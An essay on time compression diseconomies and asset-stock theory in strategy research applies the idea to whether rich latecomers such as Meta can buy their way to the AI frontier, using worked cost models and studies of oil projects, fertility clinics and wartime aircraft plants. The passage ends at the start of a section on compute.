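# Time compression diseconomies and whether latecomers can buy their way to the AI frontier

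## Assets that are bought and assets that are built

Time compression diseconomies are the losses that come with building something faster. A firm that doubles its spending and halves its schedule ends up with less than it would have at the slower pace. Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool, of the business school INSEAD, used the idea in 1989 to explain why rivals with plenty of money may still fail to copy a successful company. Artificial intelligence is now a very expensive test of their explanation. A few companies make the most capable models at any given date, known as the frontier, and several others, some of them very rich, are trying to join them.

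A latecomer with tens of billions of dollars that wants a model as good as the leader's can order chips, build data centres, hire the leaders' researchers and buy into start-ups. Meta has done all of this. According to AFP's report *Muse Wonder* (2026), in ETV Bharat, it put $14 billion into the start-up Scale AI in 2025, hired Scale's co-founder, and said that its AI-related investment could reach $145 billion in 2026. But a leader also has advantages that are not for sale, such as a team that has already trained several generations of models together. Which of the leader's advantages can the latecomer buy, and which does it have to wait for?

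### Barney's market

Jay Barney's *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986) describes the markets where companies buy the resources for their strategies. When such a market works perfectly, a resource costs about as much as it will earn for its buyer, because the other bidders foresee the same earnings and push up the price. If everyone can see that a cluster of chips will bring in $10 billion, it sells for about $10 billion, and the winning bidder makes little or no profit. A buyer does better only by judging the resource's future value more accurately than the other bidders, or by luck. Barney thought a firm could improve its judgement by studying its own skills, but could not gain an edge by studying the competitive environment, since rivals can study it too.

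This is an argument about profit. A latecomer that wants parity with the leader and can absorb the loss may still pay full price. It has a harder problem if some of what it needs is not for sale, which Dierickx and Cool (1989) argued is common in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. They wrote that Barney had assumed firms can trade every resource, and that some of his own examples made this doubtful. A business school known for good teaching cannot buy a reputation for research. A manufacturer has to cultivate its dealers' loyalty, and a firm earns customers' trust through years of honest dealing. Firms can hire workers with general skills on the market, but the skills and values specific to a firm develop on the job.

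Dierickx and Cool argued that tradeable assets cannot support a lasting lead, because rivals can buy them in the same market. A durable advantage therefore has to rest on assets that firms build themselves.

### Stocks, flows and the lawn

An asset built in this way is an asset stock, an accumulated resource such as know-how or reputation that changes only gradually. The spending or effort that adds to it and the decay that reduces it are flows. Dierickx and Cool used a bathtub to explain the difference. For research, the water in the tub is the firm's know-how, the water from the tap is current R&D spending, and a leak is know-how going out of date. A manager can raise R&D spending almost immediately, but know-how still takes time to accumulate.

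A firm's budget this year is a poor guide to its position, which depends on the stocks of assets that its past spending built up. For this reason, Dierickx and Cool called it pointless to explain differences in performance by current strategic spending alone. Their argument is a reason not to rank AI labs by their capital expenditure.

The bathtub analogy alone doesn't rule out filling the tub faster with a bigger tap, but time compression diseconomies limit how much the bigger tap helps. Dierickx and Cool introduced them with a joke in which an American visitor asks a British lord how to get a lawn like his. The lord lists good soil, the best seed and fertiliser, daily watering and weekly mowing. When the visitor says this sounds easy, the lord agrees and tells him to "just keep it up for five centuries".

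In R&D, time compression diseconomies exist when a given rate of spending over some period adds more to know-how than twice that rate over half the period. A lab that spends $1 billion a month for two years and a lab that spends $2 billion a month for one year both spend $24 billion, but if these diseconomies apply, the slower lab ends up with more know-how. The cause is diminishing returns, because time stays fixed while the other inputs grow. An MBA student may learn less in one year than in two, even with twice the teachers and books.

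Dierickx and Cool cited work from the late 1960s by the economists Scherer and Mansfield as evidence, and remarked that crash R&D programmes typically achieve less than those that spend less each year over a longer period. Their 1989 paper presented no data of its own, so it is best read as a theory with a plausible mechanism.

### How much of the dispute survived

Barney (1989) replied in the same issue of *Management Science*, arguing in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* that asset stocks extend the market model without refuting it. Building a reputation over twenty years has a cost, just as buying one would, and an analyst can compare that cost with what the reputation later earns.

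Dierickx and Cool had granted most of this. In a footnote, they accepted that Barney's argument extends straightforwardly from competition for resources on a market to competition in accumulating them. They thought a recipe for gaining an advantage was logically impossible and did not claim to offer one. Their stated subject was how long an advantage lasts once a firm has it.

Peteraf (1993), in *The Cornerstones of Competitive Advantage*, read the two sides as agreeing. Nobody can buy goodwill, but firms competing for the goodwill of the same clients can spend as much to win it as they gain from it. Peteraf thought this less likely than in an ordinary auction, because firms seldom foresee the full value of such an asset and are seldom equally good at building it. The argument may also apply to AI. If half a dozen companies expect a place at the frontier to be very valuable, they may together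 spend that full value getting there, even though none of them can buy the place from another.

Buying and building are also harder to separate than the 1989 exchange suggested. A later paper, *Strategic Factor Markets: Bargaining, Scarcity, and Resource Complementarity*, argues that a firm can profit from a purchased resource, even when every bidder has the same expectations, if its other assets complement that resource better than its rivals' do. By that reasoning, a thousand chips are worth more to a lab that already knows how to use them well than to a latecomer that pays the same price. Maritan and Peteraf (2011), in *Building a Bridge Between Resource Acquisition and Resource Accumulation*, were still urging other researchers to study the two routes together.

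### Four other obstacles, and a way round them

Dierickx and Cool list time compression diseconomies among five properties that determine how hard an asset stock is to imitate. Another is asset mass efficiencies, which make a large stock easier to add to, so a firm with a lot of know-how is often better placed to make the next breakthrough. If a stock needs a critical mass before it grows at all, a beginner may struggle to get started. Interconnectedness means that the growth of one stock depends on the level of another. For example, many product improvements start as customers' suggestions, so a manufacturer without a service network hears fewer of them and learns more slowly. In AI, model quality may similarly depend on having users.

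Asset erosion is the rate at which a stock loses value through obsolescence, forgetting or departures, and it mostly helps the follower. Suppose a leader has 100 units of know-how, a follower has 40, and both stocks erode by 5% a month. If each firm adds 5 units a month, the leader stays at 100, while the follower loses 2, adds 5 and climbs to 43. The gap halves in about fourteen months although both add the same amount. Diminishing returns to speed also hurt the leader, because it must add 5 units a month to stay at 100, whereas a firm staying at 40 needs only 2, and each unit costs more at the faster rate. Dierickx and Cool concluded that rapid erosion combined with time compression diseconomies makes a lead extremely hard to keep. People who cite time compression as the leader's protection tend to leave this out. The leader can still hold on if asset mass efficiencies or a related stock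 make its upkeep cheaper.

Causal ambiguity is uncertainty, even inside a successful firm, about what produced its success. Dierickx and Cool compared drug research to playing slot machines, where each firm plays a different machine and its odds depend on the asset stocks it already holds. A rival who copies everything visible about a successful firm may therefore be copying the wrong things.

However, Dierickx and Cool wrote in a footnote that many accumulation processes have none of these properties. Whether AI know-how has them is an empirical question, and the answer could easily differ from one part of a lab's work to another.

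A rival can also avoid imitation by finding a different asset that does the same job. Xerox dominated the market for small and medium-volume copiers and had an extensive service network that a newcomer would have needed years to match. Canon used its research strength to design copiers that needed far less servicing, so customers had much less reason to value Xerox's network. An AI latecomer could hope for a similar substitute, such as a training method that makes part of the leader's experience irrelevant.

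### How companies make a frontier model

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, software adjusts these numbers as the network processes an enormous body of text and other data, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning follows: the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Around both stages, researchers run many experiments, mostly at small scale, to find out which data, designs and settings are worth the expense of a full-size run. A company can buy the chips, but it builds up the knowledge from these experiments over time.

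The companies describe their models as the product of accumulated work, though launch announcements are weak evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). In Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*, Meta credits its newest models to earlier work on pre-training and reinforcement learning.

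As of early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead and Google is close behind. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that Fable leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that one step lower the leaders tie at 62.

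Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and the Chinese labs are behind them. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in October on an older version of the index, when Anthropic's best score was 58. On the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched later that month, the top score was 58. The strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and the best models whose weights were already public scored 32.

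Rankings change quickly, so a lab's rank on a single day is a noisy measure of the assets it has accumulated. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among labs and Google seventh. By November Google held first place until Fable 5.2 took it, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Google already had years of AI research behind it, so its jump probably owes more to release dates than to catching up.

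### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that a latecomer cannot buy its way to the frontier may mean one of two things. The weaker claim is that moving faster costs more. The 1989 definition of time compression diseconomies covers only this claim. Under that definition, if two programmes have the same total budget, the faster one achieves less, so a rich enough latecomer can respond by tripling its budget.

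The strong claim, which the lawn story illustrates, is that no price buys the asset in time. It needs an extra premise. Some steps may have to happen in sequence, as when the results of one training run determine the design of the next, so that money cannot shorten the process below a minimum duration. Or the cost of speed may rise until it exceeds anything the asset could be worth, or spending may run into a shortage of something like experienced researchers. Because the leader keeps moving, know-how that would have put a company at the frontier in January may leave it well short by December. The strong claim could therefore hold against a fast leader but not a slow one.

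Different evidence would refute the strong and weak claims. A single latecomer that reached the frontier by spending, however wastefully, would disprove the strong claim for AI but not the weak one. A rich latecomer that fell short would prove much less than it seems to, since it might have spent the money badly. The weak claim is wrong only if faster programmes get as much for the same money as slower ones. If only the weak claim holds, the latecomer's problem is how much catching up costs, which depends on how sharply the returns to spending fall as the pace increases.

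## Why going faster costs more

How much more a firm pays to go faster depends on how its progress responds to spending. Suppose that monthly progress equals monthly spending raised to a power λ (lambda), the returns exponent. If λ is 1, a firm that doubles its monthly budget doubles its monthly progress. If λ is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of spending, so the firm has to spend four times as much per month to go twice as fast. Any value below 1 means diminishing returns, so the same progress costs more in total when the firm makes it in less time, which is a time compression diseconomy.

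### The cost curve for one firm

Suppose a firm wants to build an asset stock of size K in T months, and spends the same amount s every month. Each month adds s^λ to the stock, so the firm reaches its target when T × s^λ = K. It therefore needs a monthly budget of (K/T)^(1/λ), and over T months the total is

cost = K^(1/λ) × T^(1 − 1/λ)

When λ is below 1, the power on T is negative, so a shorter schedule means a higher total. At λ = 0.5 the formula reduces to K²/T. For a stock of 12, in arbitrary units, it gives:

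| Months | Progress needed per month | Spending per month | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 48 |

Halving the schedule multiplies the cost by 2^(1/λ − 1). The cost doubles at λ = 0.5 but rises by only about 19% at λ = 0.8. Cutting the schedule from twelve months to three would raise the cost by 300% at λ = 0.5 and by 41% at λ = 0.8. A rich latecomer could easily afford the 41% increase but might have to think hard about the 300% increase.

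The same algebra quantifies the 1989 definition. A firm that doubles its spending rate for half the time ends up with 2^(λ − 1) times the stock it would have built at the original pace. That is 71% at λ = 0.5 and 87% at λ = 0.8. In the example above, a firm that spends 2 a month for six months gets a stock of about 8.5, compared with 12 if it spends 1 a month for a year.

Cost also depends on how much a firm has to build. At λ = 0.5, a firm that has to build twice as much by the same date pays four times as much. A latecomer that starts from nothing therefore pays much more than a firm that already has half of what it needs, even if the leader makes no further progress.

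These diminishing returns apply to the pace of work, not its total amount. If a firm worked through a fixed list of ideas from best to worst, the last few would be poor whether the work took one year or five, and hurrying would cost nothing extra. Hurrying costs extra when people who work at the same time can't use each other's results. Forty researchers working for one month will duplicate some work and follow some leads that a colleague's finding rules out three weeks later. Ten researchers working for four months will do less of both. Dierickx and Cool saw the same mechanism in what economists of capital investment call strictly convex adjustment costs, where a company pays more for each new machine the faster it installs them.

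The curve leaves out overheads, such as rent and idle equipment. With an overhead of 4 a month added to the example at λ = 0.5, the twelve-month programme costs 60, the six-month programme 48, and the three-month programme 60. Shortening the programme from twelve months to six therefore saves money. Going faster raises the total cost only when a firm tries to beat its cheapest schedule, and that schedule is shorter for firms with higher overheads.

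### Steps that money can't shorten

Under this formula, a firm with enough money can build the stock as fast as it likes, and the American visitor could grow his five-century lawn in a weekend. At λ = 0.5, the stock of 12 costs 144 to build in one month and about 4,300 to build in a day. These costs are high but finite, so the curve supports only the weak claim that going faster costs more.

The strong claim, that no price buys the asset in time, requires the work to have a minimum duration. Suppose the work includes ten three-week experiments, and the result of each determines the design of the next. The experiments then take thirty weeks, or about seven months. Previously, the firm in the example could have had its stock in six months for 24. Now its fastest schedule takes seven months and costs about 21, and spending 1,000 would not shorten it.

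A firm willing to waste money can avoid some of this delay by running experiments before it knows which ones it needs. Suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. The firm can run the first experiment alongside both candidates for the second, then discard the one it doesn't need. It completes two steps in three weeks and pays for three experiments instead of two. Repeating this down the chain takes fifteen weeks and fifteen experiments. Covering all ten steps at once takes three weeks and 1,023 experiments. The firm can therefore pay to finish sooner than it could by running the experiments in sequence, but the cost rises steeply. With ten possible outcomes per experiment, doing everything at once would take more than a billion experiments.

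A chain of dependent steps protects a leader best when nobody can list the plausible next steps in advance. That seems to describe exploratory research much better than, say, tuning a known design. The chain may also be shorter for a latecomer than it was for the leader. If the leader's published results show that six of the ten experiments were dead ends, the latecomer has only four to run, and its minimum time falls to twelve weeks.

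### Productivity, cycle time and absorption

Almeida Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018) returned to the idea in an encyclopedia entry, *Diseconomies of Time Compression*. They treated the time a stock needs to accumulate as a key driver of the cost of speed, and used a simulation of stocks and flows to illustrate the effects of three features of accumulation: productivity, cycle time and absorption constraints. The simulation is stylised, so it can't measure how strong these effects are in any real firm.

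Productivity is how much stock a given amount of spending produces. Suppose that one firm gets twice as much progress as another from the same monthly budget, with λ still at 0.5. It can build the stock of 12 in a year for 3, while the other firm spends 12. If it also spends 12, it finishes in three months. Halving the schedule still doubles its bill, but for any given schedule it pays a quarter of what the other firm does. A leader with better tools and more skilled staff may therefore be faster than a latecomer that spends more.

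Cycle time is the wait between starting a piece of work and being able to use the result. It sets the minimum duration of a chain of experiments, though money can sometimes reduce it. Suppose a chain has ten experiments, each requiring two weeks of computing and one week for people to study the result and design the next test. Doubling the number of chips might cut the computing to one week per experiment, which shortens the chain from thirty weeks to twenty. Even with unlimited chips, the chain would take at least ten weeks because of the human work. Buying more chips therefore helps less and less, and further gains depend on whether the firm can shorten the human work.

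Absorption constraints limit how quickly an organisation can put new people, money or experience to use. If a lab of 100 researchers wants 400, and an experienced researcher can train one newcomer every six months, the trained team can at most double every six months, so the lab needs a year to reach 400, whatever salaries it offers. A lab that starts with 25 needs two years. The first lab could hire all 300 newcomers on the first day, but each mentor would then have three of them, and many would spend months doing work that nobody had time to check. Unlike the ten experiments, this obstacle weighs more heavily on a small firm than on a large one. Some evidence suggests that hurried experience is also worth less. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that accumulated experience faster had lower success rates.

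Extra money affects the three features differently. A latecomer can make up for low productivity by spending more. Spending more also shortens cycle time, but only until the remaining steps cannot be sped up. When the limit is absorption, extra money is mostly wasted unless the latecomer can bring in a whole team that already works well together.

### When copying pays

So far we have assumed that the firm wants its stock of a resource by a deadline, whatever the cost. A company that answers to shareholders also has to compare the cost of arriving early with the revenue it would gain. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, 2007) includes both in a formal model of competing firms. It derives the rising cost of speed from diminishing returns to effort instead of assuming it, and tracks development costs and market revenues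 continuously over time. This separates two factors that determine how long an advantage lasts, namely whether a rival can profitably imitate the resource and, if so, how long that takes.

Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky's later paper, *Some Like It Free* (2012), gives the cost of finishing at time T as r × Z² / (e^(rT) − 1), where r is the interest rate and Z is the amount of stock the firm has to build for itself. This is the K²/T curve with interest added, and the two are almost the same when r is small. Because money spent later costs less in today's terms, the cheapest plan starts with low spending and raises it over time. The paper sets λ at one half to keep the mathematics manageable, so the squared term doesn't show how steep the curve is in a real industry.

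Take a follower that has to build ten units of know-how, where $1 billion a year adds one unit a year. Interest is 10%, and once the follower finishes it earns an extra $4 billion a year indefinitely. In present value, with all figures in billions of dollars, its options are:

| Years to finish | Development cost | Extra revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 33 | −12 |
| 3 | 29 | 30 | 1 |
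| 5 | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| 15 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The follower does best by taking about seven years. It could finish in two, but it would lose $12 billion. The firm lags for seven years because that pace is the most profitable, though an outsider might conclude that the leader's know-how was very hard to copy. If the prize were $16 billion a year, the same follower would finish in just under three years. How long a lead lasts therefore depends on the value of the prize as well as the difficulty of the work. This matters for AI, where investors' estimates of the prize have been enormous.

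Now suppose the prize is still $4 billion a year but the follower has to build twenty units. On any schedule, development costs more than the extra revenue is worth, so the follower never starts. At nineteen units it would start, but would take about thirty years. The strong claim holds here even without a minimum duration, because no schedule is profitable. But it applies only to a firm that insists on a profit. An owner who thinks a place at the frontier is worth more than its revenue, or who has badly overestimated that revenue, can go ahead anyway.

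Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky cited figures for Intel's 386 processor, which cost $200 million and took 48 months to develop. Finishing two weeks sooner would have added $8.6 million, or roughly 4% more money for 1% less time. That corresponds to a λ a little under 0.2, a much steeper curve than in the examples above. They also cited an estimate that a delay costs a semiconductor plant $733,000 a day in lost revenue, or about $10 million over two weeks. The figures describe different products, and revenue isn't profit, but they suggest that a chip maker might have roughly broken even by finishing two weeks sooner. With the same λ, halving the schedule would have multiplied the cost by about twenty, but a two-week change is too small to support an estimate that far out.

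### A lead that doesn't pay

Surprisingly, the 2007 paper finds that a firm can keep a competitive advantage for a long time without earning more than its rival, because the leader pays for its advantage and the follower may get part of the same know-how for free.

The 2012 model makes it possible to see how. Its numerical example has two equally capable firms, each of which earns 2 a year while neither has a new technology. When the leader has it alone, the leader earns 4 and the follower 1.9. Once both have it, each earns 3. The follower waits until the leader has finished and then copies, and some share of the leader's know-how leaks to it free of charge, which economists call a spillover. With interest at 10% a year, the model has these solutions:

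| Share that leaks | Leader finishes (year) | Follower finishes (year) | Leader's total value | Follower's total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 35 | 21.9 | 19.7 |
| 30% | 14 | 24 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| 60% | 17 | 21 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| 80% | 21 | 23 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 | 20.0 | 20.5 |

The values are the present value of revenues minus development costs, and each firm would have 20 if neither ever developed anything. When 60% of the know-how leaks, the leader has the technology to itself for more than four years but still ends up with slightly less than the follower, and the gap is larger at 80%. The long schedules result from the numbers Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky picked, so the pattern matters more than the exact lengths.

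The table also shows why a follower might not want to copy as much as it can. More leakage makes copying faster and cheaper, but it also shortens the leader's time alone in the market, which is the leader's main reason to hurry. The leader therefore takes 30 years with complete leakage, compared with 12 with none, and the follower can't copy what the leader hasn't finished. The follower gets the technology soonest when about 60% leaks and earns the most when about 80% does. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky had already found in 2007 that imitators sometimes gain from lower absorptive capacity, the ability to take in and use outside knowledge. In the later model, this happens when the leader earns much more alone than it does once both firms have the technology.

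A leader can also benefit from leaking some of its know-how. If nothing leaks in this example, the follower does slightly better by developing the technology in parallel than by waiting to copy it, and the leader ends up with 21.2. If the leader gives away a tenth of its know-how, the follower does better by waiting, so the leader has a longer period alone and ends up with 21.6. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky thought that Intel had hurt its profits by refusing to share. Before the Pentium processor, Intel shared its chip designs, and AMD waited and imitated. Later Intel refused to share, and AMD started developing its own designs in parallel. The case is suggestive, but much else changed in the chip industry over those years.

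The 2007 paper recommended that an innovator selling licences to its knowledge license all of it or none. The later advice to give away a small part for free is slightly at odds with this, but the gift is meant to stop a rival from starting its own project, whereas a licence brings in money from the rival.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to AI labs. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky argued that their approach is especially useful for resources that firms develop through internal projects with identifiable stopping times. Training a single AI model is such a project, but the know-how behind it keeps growing with no end date. In their analysis, the leader also faces only one rival. A frontier lab that slowed down because a latecomer was copying it would lose ground to the other frontier labs, so followers in AI may copy freely without making the leaders less eager to go first.

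## Tests of the effect in other industries

Companies may be far from the point where going faster raises their costs. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, studied 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010 and found that most were too slow. Strategy scholars had long assumed that speed raises costs.

### Building faster and cheaper

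Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida estimated each project's time-cost elasticity, the percentage by which its cost changes when the firm finishes 1% sooner. A positive elasticity means the faster project costs more, which is a time compression diseconomy, while a negative one means the firm would have saved money by hurrying. About 88% of the projects had negative elasticities and only 12% had positive ones. On average, a firm could have cut $6.3 million from the cost of a project by finishing a month earlier.

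Diminishing returns can produce both results. In the earlier example with overheads, the firm's cheapest schedule was six months. If it takes twelve months, finishing 1% sooner cuts its costs by about 0.6%. If it takes three months, finishing 1% sooner raises them by about 0.6%. Returns diminish equally fast in both cases. A negative elasticity therefore shows that a firm could save money by finishing sooner, but not how steeply its costs would rise if it went faster than its cheapest schedule. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida wrote that their results do not negate time compression diseconomies, and suggest only that such diseconomies are less common than scholars had assumed.

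Nearly nine in ten projects were slower than their cheapest schedule. This is surprising because finishing early also brings in revenue sooner, so a firm that wants the most profit should work somewhat faster than its cheapest schedule. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida attribute the delays to inefficiencies and frictions, some of which may have been outside managers' control. If a dispute halts work on a pipeline while the contractor keeps charging for its crews, the project ends up late and over budget, even though nobody could have chosen a faster plan.

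Projects were more time-efficient at firms that were larger, had more experienced managers or invested more in R&D, and in richer, more politically stable countries. A newcomer with money can't quickly acquire experienced management, so it may not achieve the savings that were possible in theory.

*Speed and Tobin's Q*, an earlier working paper by Pacheco-De-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2008), also suggests that speed is partly a skill. It compared how quickly firms built large oil and gas facilities from 1996 to 2005 with the average for their industry, then related the difference to Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Some firms were fast because of what the paper calls dynamic capabilities, roughly their skill at reorganising their resources. For these firms, building 5% (about one month) faster than the industry norm added an average of $214.3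 million to market value. Good corporate governance made the effect larger, and debt often made it smaller.

That figure is much larger than $6.3 million, but it is the value of a whole firm's speed across its investments, while the $6.3 million is the cost of one project. Investors would also count the revenue from opening a facility sooner. If the interpretation is right, the ability to build quickly is itself an asset stock, and a firm that starts with little of it will pay more to meet the same schedule.

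### Learning in a hurry

Unlike an oil company, which mostly knows what it is trying to build, a fertility clinic improves by treating patients and working out why some treatments fail. Its success rate therefore tends to rise with the number of treatments it has carried out, a relationship known as its learning curve. Srikanth and colleagues found that UK clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates and shallower learning curves. If two clinics have each carried out 1,000 treatments, the one that took two years would tend to have learned less than the one that took four.

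This supports the weak claim that clinics learn less per treatment when they grow faster. But a latecomer also cares about where it will be on a particular date, and by that measure the faster clinic may still be ahead. As an invented example, suppose a slow clinic does 250 treatments a year and gains one percentage point of success from each 250, while a fast clinic does 500 a year and gains only 0.7 points from each 250. After 1,000 treatments each, the slow clinic has gained 4 points and the fast one 2.8. After two years, however, the slow clinic has gained only 2 points and the fast one 2.8. The fast clinic would be behind on that date only if it gained less than half as much per treatment as the slow one. Srikanth and colleagues describe the fastest-growing clinics as slower to improve, which could mean that they fall behind by date or only that they improve less per treatment.

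The proposed explanation is that different parts of a clinic learn at different rates. Fertility treatment involves several groups of specialists, including the doctors who collect the eggs and the embryologists who fertilise them and grow the embryos. If the embryologists adapt to a larger caseload in three months and the doctors need a year, fast growth may leave the two groups poorly coordinated for most of that year. Two other results fit this explanation. The penalty was worse at clinics that mainly treated complex cases, which probably need closer coordination, and milder at clinics that employed an integrator to coordinate the specialists.

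The integrator result suggests that latecomers can reduce the penalty through better organisation. However, clinics choose how fast to grow, and the ones that grow fastest may differ in other ways, such as the staff they hire or the patients they accept. The association between speed and success is therefore weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

Evidence from structural biology is stronger on causation and comes from a setting closer to a race between research labs. Hill and Stein (2024), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public repository of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. It includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. They measured each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts researchers knew in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier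 papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Teams also finished them over two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, but the results barely changed when Hill and Stein controlled for complexity. Human proteins attract more competition and are slightly less complex on average, yet their quality was still more than 0.2 standard deviations lower than that of other proteins. Quality also fell less as potential rose in structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded and care less about publishing first. These checks are good evidence that racing lowers quality.

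Hill and Stein show that quality needs time and that competition reduces the time teams take. This is still not quite a time compression diseconomy in the 1989 sense, because a team that stops two months early has probably also spent less in total. Racing also didn't put good structures permanently out of reach, since later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. It did waste money, because solving them again almost always required a completely new experiment. In the published version, Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving these rushed structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

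### Learning faster under pressure

American aircraft production in the Second World War suggests that learning can sometimes be sped up. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 planes during the war, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. The industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone. Economists have long treated this as a classic case of learning by doing, in which a factory becomes more productive as its total output grows.

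The older evidence is hard to interpret because the government sent orders to the factories it expected to deliver quickly, so a factory may have produced more because it was improving, rather than improved because it produced more. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) avoids this problem by using changes in military strategy. When the armed forces wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, bomber factories received more orders for reasons largely unrelated to each factory's efficiency. Ilzetzki measured these shifts in demand by the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, with monthly reports of the labour hours each plant spent on its latest plane.

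Productivity rose by about a third of a percent for each extra 1% of demand. In the year after a rise in demand, plants that were already using their workers and machines intensively improved 60% to 100% more than the others. Pressure seems to have helped most at the plants with the least room to simply work harder, which seriously weakens the claim that speed always makes learning worse.

Ilzetzki found that these gains took deliberate effort and didn't come automatically with output. The plants switched from nearly handmade production to making standardised products on production lines, subcontracted work, and took steps to keep workers from quitting or missing shifts. Mass production was already established in other industries, so part of what the aircraft plants learned was how to apply an existing method. The armed forces made mass production easier by agreeing to accept standard models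 and customise them later at separate centres. Under most contracts, the government reimbursed the plants' audited costs and added a fixed fee, so a plant could try something expensive without bearing much of the loss.

Borrowed know-how also helps to explain why American fertility clinics fared very differently from British ones. *Getting Down to Business* (La Forgia and Bodner, 2024) compares changes at clinics after a chain bought them with changes at other clinics over the same period. Clinics that joined a chain carried out 27.2% more treatment cycles, and their success rates rose by 13.6%.

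Clinics in chains were nearly twice as likely to advertise discounts, so their growth could have brought in patients who were easier to treat. But *Getting Down to Business* reports that live birth rates rose more at clinics that joined higher-quality chains. Sharing know-how would produce that pattern, while an influx of easier patients wouldn't obviously do so. Each extra cycle at a chain clinic added about one cycle to its local market, and clinics outside chains didn't perform fewer cycles, so the growth didn't come from taking rivals' patients.

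The parent chain already knows what the clinic needs to learn and wants it to succeed. In AI, the latecomer is usually the one that lacks know-how. It may buy a smaller company to acquire it, but the companies with the most know-how are competitors with strong reasons not to share it.

### Slack, learning and frontier models

These findings mostly fit together if we distinguish slack from learning. Slack is time that adds little to the project, such as waiting for a permit, a late delivery or a manager's decision. A firm that removes it finishes sooner and saves money. Learning takes time because people have to get results, understand them and change what they do next. Hurrying it usually means acting on fewer or poorly understood results, unless someone who already knows the answer is willing to share it.

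The distinction is useful, but the studies don't prove it. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida measured what projects cost, while Srikanth and colleagues measured how well clinics treated patients. Some of the faster oil projects may have been cheaper and worse, and some of the fast-growing clinics may have been cheaper per patient. A clean test would measure cost and quality in the same firms, for both construction and learning. The aircraft study also makes the distinction less clear, because the same pressure that exposed slack, such as absent workers, pushed plants to learn better methods.

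Building a frontier model includes building data centres, which is much like building oil or gas facilities. Both are large, familiar kinds of physical project, with contractors, equipment orders and permits, so a firm with good project managers may well build a data centre faster without paying much more. A latecomer's speed at this stage is therefore poor evidence that it can catch up at the others.

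AI research has more in common with the fertility clinics. A lab has specialists in data, pre-training, reinforcement learning and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a change in one area can upset another. If these groups learn at different speeds, a lab that expands quickly may suffer the same penalty as a fast-growing clinic, and may benefit from someone whose job is to connect them. AI research also resembles protein research. The most valuable projects attract the most competitors, so they may also be the most rushed, and a serious mistake in a large training run may be as hard to repair afterwards as a poor crystal structure.

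The comparison with clinics is limited because AI labs get feedback differently. A clinic has to wait about two weeks after treatment to learn whether a patient is pregnant and about nine months for a birth, and money can't shorten a pregnancy. An AI lab can shorten some of its waits by buying more chips. When one team finds a better training method, the rest of the lab can use the same code that afternoon, but an embryologist's manual skill can't be copied that way. This suggests that AI research is easier to speed up than clinical learning. Measuring how much easier would take evidence from AI labs, not from clinics or oilfields.

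Success also means something different in AI. A refinery that opens a month late still refines oil, and a clinic that improves slowly still treats patients, but a latecomer in AI has to catch rivals that are still improving. None of these studies followed a firm trying to do that.

The range of speeds also differs. In the oil and gas facility data, one month was about 5% of the industry norm, which implies a typical schedule of roughly twenty months. A latecomer trying to do in one year what took the leader three would have to cut the schedule by two-thirds, which may be far past the point where hurrying saves money.

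## What a frontier lab is made of, and which parts take time

To match a leading AI lab, a latecomer needs six asset stocks: compute, the results of past experiments, skill at very large training runs, the software for those runs, data, and routines that let its teams work together. It can buy some of these within months, while others grow only as fast as people can run tests and learn from them.

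### Compute

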